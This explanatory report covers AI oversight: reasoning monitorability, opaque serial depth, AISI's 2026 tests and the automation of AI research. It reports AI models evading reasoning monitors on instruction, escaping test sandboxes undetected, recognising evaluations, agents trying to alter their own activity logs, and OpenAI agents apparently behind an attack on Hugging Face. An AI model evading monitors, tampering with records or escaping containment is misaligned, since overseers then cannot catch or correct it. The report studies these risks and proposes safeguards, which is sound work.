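| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of training episodes | A separate technical error |
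| OpenAI | Several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Some of the models that assign scores could see the reasoning |

The 8% error went unnoticed for a long time, though Redwood does not say exactly how long. It was already present when Anthropic trained Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. Anthropic reported it in a risk update for Mythos Preview, whose system card is dated 7 April. By then the error had affected three models.

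A spot check would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 will include at least one more than 99.9% of the time. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 was much harder to find this way, because the same sample would have had at most a 1% chance of including it. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in a saved attempt and checking whether the score changes. It estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken one person a few hours, and that building a reasonably reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks. Redwood admits it is guessing about another company's systems, but even ten times the effort would have been small compared with the cost of training three models.

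The post about Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning text out of its scoring. OpenAI then reported that it had also mistakenly exposed reasoning text to scoring. It found the problem by running an automated system for detecting such exposure, which it had built, on past training.

OpenAI looked for damage in several ways. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grading models' scores. OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the monitorability score. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately scored reasoning text to see how much scoring it took to change the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

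Redwood's reviewer found this fairly persuasive, and says it removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these tests to detect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in one attempt in a thousand, and the grading model marked it down whenever it saw this. Since only 1.5% of attempts were exposed, this would affect 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives 1.5 in ten thousand, which is ten times too high.) Training at this scale involves so many attempts that the model might still learn to leave out such statements, and its monitorability score would not change. The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that something like this happened.

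Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal a harmful plan while the model was carrying it out. OpenAI would mainly have lost an early warning about what its model was inclined to do. Accepting the test results also requires a lot of trust in OpenAI, which keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. Redwood's reviewer says the evidence would not convince anyone who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

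Accidents of this kind may matter less than ordinary training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he attributes this mainly to models not distinguishing sharply between reasoning and answers. If he is right, fixing every accidental exposure would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Opaque serial depth

The choices discussed so far affect what a model writes when it has to write, but a different architecture could let it do long calculations without writing anything. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of consecutive computing steps a model can carry out without passing through readable text.

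Suppose a problem has 12 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model can complete 3 steps in one pass through its layers. The model has to write down a result after steps 3, 6 and 9, and a reader can check all three. If the model instead runs the same layers four times before it writes anything, it can complete all 12 steps and write only the answer. Its opaque serial depth, measured in these steps, rises from 3 to 12.

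Redwood Research has turned the idea into a standard that outsiders could apply. It counts elementary operations, each of which combines two numbers into one. For an ordinary transformer, the result is roughly

depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and both logarithms are rounded up. Logarithms appear because a computer can add up many numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes few rounds even for a long list. An invented model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. If it ran its layers ten times before each token, its depth would be 51,600.

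For comparison, Redwood finds that no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly because developers have given models more time to reason mainly by letting them write more. Redwood calculates that doubling depth through looping would match years of growth under the current approach. Designs that pass their internal state from one step to the next without choosing a word could increase depth much more. A thousand such steps would give the invented model a depth of about 5 million.

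Anyone with the details of a model's design can calculate its depth before training begins, but not its monitorability. However, depth measures how much hidden reasoning a model could do, not how much it does or whether any of it is harmful. It also doesn't reflect most effects of training, so a shallow model would still get a low figure even if its text had become gibberish. Some high figures are misleading too. DeepSeek V4-Pro's high depth comes from long chains of very small calculations, and Redwood attributes it to a flaw in its own definition of depth.

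### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before producing each token. It is not publicly known whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, works this way. Redwood says the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant factor. This is a cautious statement from a critic, and it falls well short of showing that Astra has recurrent depth. Changes in training could also explain the lower monitorability.

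OpenAI's own model card for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to passages from the card reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, this means that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its own misbehaviour. OpenAI tested Astra both with and without an incentive to evade the monitor.

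It also tested whether Astra could shape its reasoning text on request, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that can't do this when asked probably can't do it to hide something either. Evidence from early 2026 was reassuring. In a study of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, the models followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, the study itself, found that larger models had more control, but that longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning were associated with less. Heavier training on outcomes therefore does not damage every aspect of monitorability. The researchers concluded that such control was unlikely to undermine monitoring at the time, and recommended that developers keep measuring it.

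The reassurance lasted about half a year. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports OpenAI's finding that, when reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning.

OpenAI acknowledges in its safety statement on Astra that the model could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but gives several reasons for not treating this as an emergency. The findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI has seen no evidence of hidden messages in innocent-looking reasoning, which suggests that the risk may be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra is also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a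 simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it produced roughly half as many of the more serious warnings as Sol.

Better behaviour can outweigh some loss of monitorability, since a monitor has less to catch. But better behaviour is hard to distinguish from a loss of monitorability when the evidence for it comes from monitoring. If any of the warnings in that simulation depended on reading the reasoning, a model that was harder to read would have triggered fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

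Press reports describe the same trade-off more dramatically. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models that may be getting both safer and harder to monitor, with nobody clearly responsible for balancing the two. TNW (2026) covered a public dispute between Greenblatt and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both had signed the 2025 position paper. Pachocki wrote that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His worry is reasonable, because rivals will have a reason to copy Astra's design if they come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it owes its abilities to reasoning nobody can read.

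### The UK institute's tests

AISI's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), drew on 25 expert interviews to map how developers might lose the ability to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents. On 2 December, AISI published measurements from its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

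AISI tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any steps. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning something harmful. But Korbak and colleagues based much of their case on dangerous tasks being too hard to do without written reasoning, and that is now true of fewer tasks.

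In another test, AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being instructed to.

In a test of monitors that see only actions, AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not disclose, did so in 32%. These results matter for reasoning text because records of actions are the obvious fallback if the text becomes useless.

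The 45% figure comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. It excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If refusals count as failures, the model succeeded in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. In 96% of runs in one evaluation before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. When OpenAI examined six models, they wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions, according to Exame. Developers could still read these suspicions, but the gap means they can't assume that a model reasons the same way in real use as it does in a test.

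Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained readable during these attempts. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

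### Whether developers can recover what they lose

Developers can reverse most of these losses, but only by giving up some progress. If training has made the text less informative, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, and lose whatever the model has learned since. If the architecture is the cause, no checkpoint of that model will help, so the developer has to go back to an older and probably weaker model or train a new one from scratch.

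Redwood points out that a company loses least by abandoning an architecture while it is still a research prototype. Once a company has trained its flagship on the design and sold it to customers, returning to readable reasoning means offering them a worse product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a developer that might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. That would be an easy decision, but companies will find it much harder to turn down a large gain in capability, particularly if a competitor has already made the same change.

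A successor trained on an affected model's outputs may also inherit its reasoning habits, as GPT-5.5 inherited the goblins. Redwood warns that a model with low opaque depth could still inherit some dangers if it learned from one with high depth. A company that went back to an ordinary architecture but still trained on the newer model's outputs might recover only part of what it had lost.

Some evidence suggests that developers can train for monitorability directly. Yan and Hewitt collected training attempts that had received different scores and asked a language model to infer what the reward seemed to favour. They kept the description that most helped an untrained model score well and included it in the prompt during training. The models then discussed the reward openly. One wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution." Monitorability improved on average by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending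 on the measure. The researchers did not need to know the flaw in the reward in advance.

The method worked on simple, consistent flaws that a language model could describe in a sentence. A reward that is usually right but wrong in rare circumstances would be much harder to describe. The method also encourages a model to write down its reasons but does not make this necessary. If an architecture lets a model do most of its reasoning internally, the model might learn to add a description of the reward and still leave out much else.

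The developer may also be able to correct faults by other means. OpenAI is investigating monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. Korbak and colleagues thought in 2025 that such methods would need further research breakthroughs before anyone could rely on them to oversee agents. If the methods become reliable in time, the loss of readable reasoning will matter much less. But a developer can't recover reasoning that a model never wrote. If the developer discovers a harmful action months later, it can examine the records of what the agent did, but it may never establish why the agent did it.

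### Disclosure, commitments and bans

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to do the following:

- Report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification. This would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company.
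- Share their evidence on monitorability regularly, for example every six months, and let outside experts check it and run their own experiments.
- Publish a policy that identifies the architectures they consider risky, the evidence that would clear one of them, and how they would trade performance against monitorability.

Redwood thinks a verifier would not need to see a secret design. The verifier could interview employees, who could also confidentially report false claims to it. Some commercially valuable information would still get out. The companies' reports would also help with Pachocki's worry about confused reporting, since companies would no longer have to guess whether a rival had given up readable reasoning. But disclosure would not force a company to change course, even if it published an alarming figure every six months.

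A company could go further and commit to an outcome, for instance that a monitor will catch at least a stated share of misbehaviour in agreed tests. It could then use any architecture that passed. Such a commitment would also cover damage from training, which opaque depth does not measure. However, an adequate test would be hard to design. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much monitorability is enough, and Redwood's review shows how a model could stop writing down something important while its score stayed the same. Models that recognise tests also make the results harder to trust. The company would get the result only after paying for the training, when it has most reason to dispute a failure.

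A regulator could enforce a ban on models above a set opaque depth before training starts, but Redwood's proposal does not include one. Such a limit would be simple, but it would prohibit a deep model that outside testers had found easy to monitor and permit a shallow one whose reasoning had become useless for monitoring. It might also prevent research into better methods. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning in its present form could interfere with safety techniques that train the reasoning.

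Both a ban and a commitment to outcomes would need most of the information that disclosure provides, so disclosure is the sensible place to start. Disclosure would be much more useful if a large increase in depth obliged the company to test a small version of the new design before building a large one. Redwood suggests something close to this, an extra review whenever a new architecture greatly increases the depth of a leading model. But by then the company has already trained the model, and a review of a smaller prototype would come while the design was still easy to abandon.

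## Handing AI research and engineering to AI systems

AI companies now use their models to do much of the work of building the next ones. A fault in one model can pass into its successor's code, training data or tests, and the people who have to find the fault may not have written any of that material. The models' written reasoning, which might have shown where the fault came from, is also becoming less informative.

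### One development cycle

Suppose a team wants its next model to be better at fixing software bugs. The team has to choose experiments, write the code to run them, make training tasks, score the model's attempts, and decide whether the results are good enough to use.

People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the output of the company's coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether models could make more of these decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time.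 But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model may give a good second opinion to someone who is stuck, but a team that always followed its suggestions would probably abandon many good ideas. The team would have trouble noticing this mistake, because it wouldn't see the results of the experiments it didn't run.

Models do far more of the coding. Coding is the easiest step to hand over safely because engineers can run the code and see whether it works. However, code that passes every test can still contain a fault.

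For the training tasks, the team needs thousands of broken programs, each with a checker that tests whether a repair is correct. If a model writes the tasks and the checkers, any error in a checker will train the new model to do something wrong. For example, a checker that accepts repairs that only silence an error message will train the model to silence error messages. Nobody will read thousands of checkers, so people may not notice this behavior until customers complain.

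Many repairs also require someone to judge quality, such as whether other programmers could understand the new code. Companies already use models to make such judgements during training. A scoring model that slightly prefers some style will pass that preference on to the model being trained, much as a faulty reward led OpenAI's models to keep mentioning goblins. If the new model then scores its successor's attempts, the preference may grow.

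Finally, someone has to review the results. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. The company tested it on past incidents on its public website, claude.ai, and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer adds protection. But it would have missed the rest, and the test doesn't show how often it would have raised false alarms.

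When models do most of the steps in AI research and engineering, someone on the team has to use logs to reconstruct the reasons for choices that a person doing the work could usually have explained.

### Whether anyone can review the work in time

A researcher can use a model as an assistant, asking it for suggestions but doing the work herself. She can also delegate the work to the model and review it before it takes effect. But a company can also delegate work that takes effect before anyone could review it, in which case reviewers can explain a fault afterward but can't prevent it.

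What matters is whether

time to review < time until the result becomes costly to undo

A company that delegates work to AI systems can make this safer by delaying when the work takes effect, as well as by reviewing it faster. For example, if an AI system writes a flawed training task, the task is easy to remove while it waits in a folder for a week. If it goes into a training run that same night, removing it the next day may mean repeating part of the run.

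The usual measures of automation don't show whether a person checks AI's work before it takes effect. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic uses to grade its research and engineering. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI performs large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. That person may check everything before it takes effect or may find out about it the following week.

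Anthropic relies on automatic monitors to cover this gap. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person.

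Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the flagged transcripts are one or two in every thousand. The agents must therefore produce roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people look at about one in every one or two million. People may see only 50 cases because only 50 needed their attention, or because the filter misses most violations. A company can find out which by planting violations and counting how many the filter misses.

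### How much of the work AI does

Most of the published figures come from the companies themselves, and they count different things.

| Claim | What it counts | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | Anthropic |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development (August 2026) | Work at AL4, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, with its own models rating the work |
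| OpenAI has an automated "research intern" (September 2026) | A system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before (November 2026) | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | METR |

The 80% figure probably slightly understates Claude's share of the code. Anthropic cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude come from programs that generate code automatically. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experiments. But lines of code are a poor measure of work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this increase almost certainly overstates the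 gain in productivity.

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype based on Slack messages and other internal records. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic measured none at AL5. There is no standard way to measure this, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI did. If Claude tends to overrate its own part, the index will be too high.

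OpenAI's intern needs a lot of supervision. Over six months, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. But use is growing quickly. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

METR's figure is the newest, and the only one in the table from outside the companies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded after an 11-week investigation that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one. The 95% confidence interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributes most of the acceleration to AI, though people remain in control of the process. Staff using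 the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The gap between that figure and METR's estimate of 1.9 may reflect bottlenecks elsewhere, but it is also a reason to distrust self-reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already cited research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

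Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions either. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted.

METR's earlier review also criticised Anthropic's argument about risk for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This speedup matters for correction because people can fall behind their agents well before AL5.

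### Approval that exists only on paper

A company can still require a person to approve every change after that approval has stopped being much of a check. At first, an engineer reads each change. As AI agents produce more, she reads their summaries and opens the code only if something looks odd. Later she approves changes to parts of the system she has never worked on, because the tests pass and the last hundred changes were fine. Each step saves time and does no visible harm. At a software company where He and colleagues measured code review, about half of the approvals came without comment.

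Shu and Wei distinguish reviewers who reconstruct a decision from those who only approve it. A reviewer who has reconstructed a decision can explain why the agent chose that change over the alternatives and what would show that it was a mistake. Shu and Wei suggest measuring how often people override AI systems, because they expect overrides to become rarer as approval becomes a formality.

Overrides also become rarer when the AI improves. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, and treats this as evidence that Claude writes working code. It probably is, but less attentive supervisors would produce the same trend. A company could separate the two explanations by adding a few known faults to the changes awaiting approval and checking whether reviewers catch them.

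*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that a reviewer who reads the AI agent's conclusion before forming a view no longer provides an independent check. She will tend to look where the agent looked. Having her form an opinion first solves this, but it uses up most of the time that delegation was supposed to save, so it is practical only for important decisions.

People can also reasonably stop approving every action an AI system takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often. They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching works when the trouble is visible and develops slowly enough for a person to interrupt.

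Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Designing for Doubt* that when an agent carries on despite missing information, it typically leaves no record of the assumption it made. In one example, a user tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus without specifying which Sarah or how much. If the agent guesses, the approver sees only a well-formed payment, and later steps may build on the guess. Common tests of agents encourage guessing, because a lucky guess scores as well as a checked answer, while asking a question uses up turns.

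Their alternative is to have the software around the agent block an action when required information is missing, the agent can't confirm the state of the system, or nobody has authorised the step. The agent then has to ask, check or hand over the task. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, this blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and the agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios. About one hazardous action in ten still got through, so the method can't be the only safeguard for anything irreversible. But it gives people a small number of specific questions, and they are more likely to think about which Sarah should get the money than about whether to approve a batch of 200 payments.

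### Many actions with a small risk each

According to the formula Shu and Wei use, 10,000 independent actions that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing irreversible damage have about a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

Real agents must be much safer than this. At a billion decisions a month, the same rate would give Anthropic about 100,000 irreversible losses a month, and people would have noticed that many. Most decisions are presumably about small matters, such as which file to open.

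To keep the chance of any loss below 1% a month at that volume, the average risk per decision would have to be below about 1 in 100 billion, a level nobody could confirm by testing. Even if only one decision in a thousand could do lasting damage, the limit for each of those decisions would be about 1 in 100 million.

Cutting the number of dangerous actions is a more practical solution. If the agents could take only 100 potentially irreversible actions a month, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would keep the total risk at about 1% a month. A person could also review all 100 properly. This is a strong argument for restricting what agents may do, and it doesn't require estimating how trustworthy they are.

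These sums assume independence, but agents built on one model share its weights, and often its instructions and tools as well, so they tend to fail together. Suppose 10,000 actions each have the same 1 in 10,000 risk but fail together to different degrees:

| How the actions fail | Chance of at least one loss | Losses if any occur |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 |
| In 100 separate groups, each failing as a whole | 1% | Usually 100 |
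| All together | 0.01% | 10,000 |

The expected number of losses is one in every row. Clustering makes it less likely that any losses occur, so it helps if a single loss would be a catastrophe, but it hurts if the company could cope with one loss and not with a hundred at once.

Clustering also makes it harder to learn from experience. When failures cluster, people have no chance to find the cause of the first one before the others happen, as they usually would if failures were independent. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety. In the second row, 99 out of every 100 sets of 10,000 actions would pass without a loss, so a company might well conclude that its agents were safe and give them more permissions.

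### Nine days before OpenAI identified its own agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of how long such faults can go unattributed. According to OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

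Employees who attack another company know they did it, but when AI agents do it, the developer has to suspect them and then check its records to find out. OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated, so it presumably had little reason to connect them with an attack elsewhere. Its monitoring also seems to have had gaps, since *Research acceleration* says OpenAI expanded its monitoring coverage afterwards.

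OpenAI acted quickly once it knew about the problem. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, and it later restored the service with tighter restrictions. So nearly all of the delay was in noticing and diagnosing the problem. At the rate Anthropic reported for August, agents would make about 290 million decisions in nine days.

### Automated repair

The best reply to these worries is that AI speeds up correction as well as development. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

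In 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a cybersecurity competition that forbade human help. Ghanem reports that the competing AI systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those. They also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 a task. A developer that refused to use AI would leave its users exposed to faults like these for longer.

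In both cases, people could confirm the repair without relying on the system that made it. The training jobs stopped crashing, and the competition's organisers knew where they had planted the flaws. It is harder to tell whether someone has fixed a model's tendency to flatter users or mislead its developers.

Anthropic has tried handing over research on that kind of problem too. In April 2026 it published a project in which agents based on Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings with one another and tried again. Anthropic measured success between a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers:

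gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 90%, to use invented numbers, the researchers would have reached about 67% and the agents about 89%.

The result is impressive, but the comparison favors the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people working a normal week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' methods did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. One possible reason is that agents that spend hundreds of hours trying to raise one score will find some methods that work only for that score.

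The project also needed the correct answers to set the ceiling. A developer whose model outperforms its staff at a task may have no correct answers to check the model against. This is the problem the agents were studying, so their solution is hard to trust where people would most need it.

### Who checks the repairer

A model that repairs a faulty model from the same family may share the fault and fail to detect it. Ghanem argues that some checks can be independent without being human. A program that tests for a particular security flaw doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and a mathematical proof can rule out certain errors. These checks cover only the faults that someone has specified. He leaves people to decide what the system is supposed to do, be accountable for it, and stop it as a last resort.

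Deciding what the system should do is the hardest of these. If OpenAI had asked an agent in April 2025 to improve GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings, the agent could have fully succeeded and made the sycophancy worse. A developer can protect itself somewhat by hiding some tests from the agents making repairs, having people write some of them, and repeating the tests after release, but these measures don't help if nobody thinks to test for the fault.

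Automated repairs also need reviewing. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The drop in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but it doesn't show that they caused no other problems. A reviewer spending 15 minutes on each fix would need more than 200 hours, which is over a month of full-time work. Fast repair therefore adds to the number of changes that nobody has read, and a company has to decide whether the known fault was worse than any the fixes may have introduced. In this case it probably was, because the fixes reduced the errors so much.

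### Taking the work back

A company can switch off its agents in minutes. Going back to doing the work without them would be much harder.

An engineer who merges code at eight times her old rate merges as much in three months as she used to in two years. Even if half of that is padding, after a year she is responsible for four years' worth of code, most of it written by AI agents under her direction. If the agents became unavailable, or the company stopped trusting them, she would have to maintain all of it at roughly her old speed. The company could hire more people, but they would have to learn the system, and the staff who would normally teach them might not know it either.

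There are early signs of such a change. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen at the office hours several teams held for researchers whose experiments weren't working, and that one team has stopped holding them. Researchers ask the agents instead. The teams welcome this because it frees skilled people for other work, but the sessions were also one way staff learned how the infrastructure breaks. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

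Shu and Wei describe how an organisation also adapts to the agents by redesigning its dashboards around a model's outputs, cutting staff and letting its procedures for unusual cases lapse. A delegation that managers intended as a trial then becomes hard to reverse, though nobody decided to make it permanent. Shu and Wei offer no data, and the effect should be weaker where a company regularly swaps one model for another, because its staff then have to understand at least how the model connects to everything else.

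A company could test how well its staff can still work without AI agents by having a team diagnose a real but harmless fault on their own. Like rehearsing a rollback, the exercise would be unpopular because it takes people away from work that seems more urgent. If the team can't find the fault, the company can still reserve part of the work for people while some of them remember how to do it.

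## Depending on too few models, suppliers and skills

Engineers who can still work without AI agents may notice a fault that the agents have missed, and they can take over if an organisation has to switch the agents off. A second model or supplier can do the same. An organisation that lets these alternatives lapse has nothing to check a faulty system against and no replacement once it finds the fault.

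### Two checkers that miss the same faults

Suppose a company has two AI models check its work, and each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If their errors tend to coincide, the share that both miss is

both miss = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

where m is each checker's miss rate and c is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, one checker alone would miss 100. Adding an independent checker cuts that to 10, but adding the correlated one cuts it only to 55. The company can't tell which kind it has bought from the accuracy of each checker alone. It has to compare their mistakes.

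Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
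|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm, from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These percentages leave out questions that only one model got wrong, so they are not correlations like the one in the example. They do show how often comparing answers would fail to give a warning, because two models with the same wrong answer seem to confirm each other. If their wrong answers differ, somebody may notice the disagreement and look into it.

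Buying models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the best models made the most similar mistakes. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer or base architecture made a larger difference, of 7 or 8 points. Models sold under different brands may also have an undisclosed common origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to nearly all of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

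Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys. Both leaderboards use questions from MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, or a harder version of it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the original test's questions contain an error. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. This would inflate agreement most among accurate models, since they make fewer real mistakes. Wrong keys may also explain some of the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024).

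Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a task without an answer key, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Measured against the researchers' own ratings, the errors of models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. But because every model was compared with the same human ratings, any oddity in those ratings would look like an error that all the models shared.

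Newer models still make similar mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Shared training data is a plausible cause, and if so, switching suppliers would do little to help.

### AI judges and models like themselves

A model that grades other models' answers will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake itself, and will reject a correct answer that contradicts that mistake. Kim and colleagues tested this using the most accurate model from each company as the judge. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

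*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap after allowing for their accuracy. It found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. One judge, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, marked roughly 8,700 answers from each of more than 30 open-weight models, so the result doesn't depend on just a few pairs of models.

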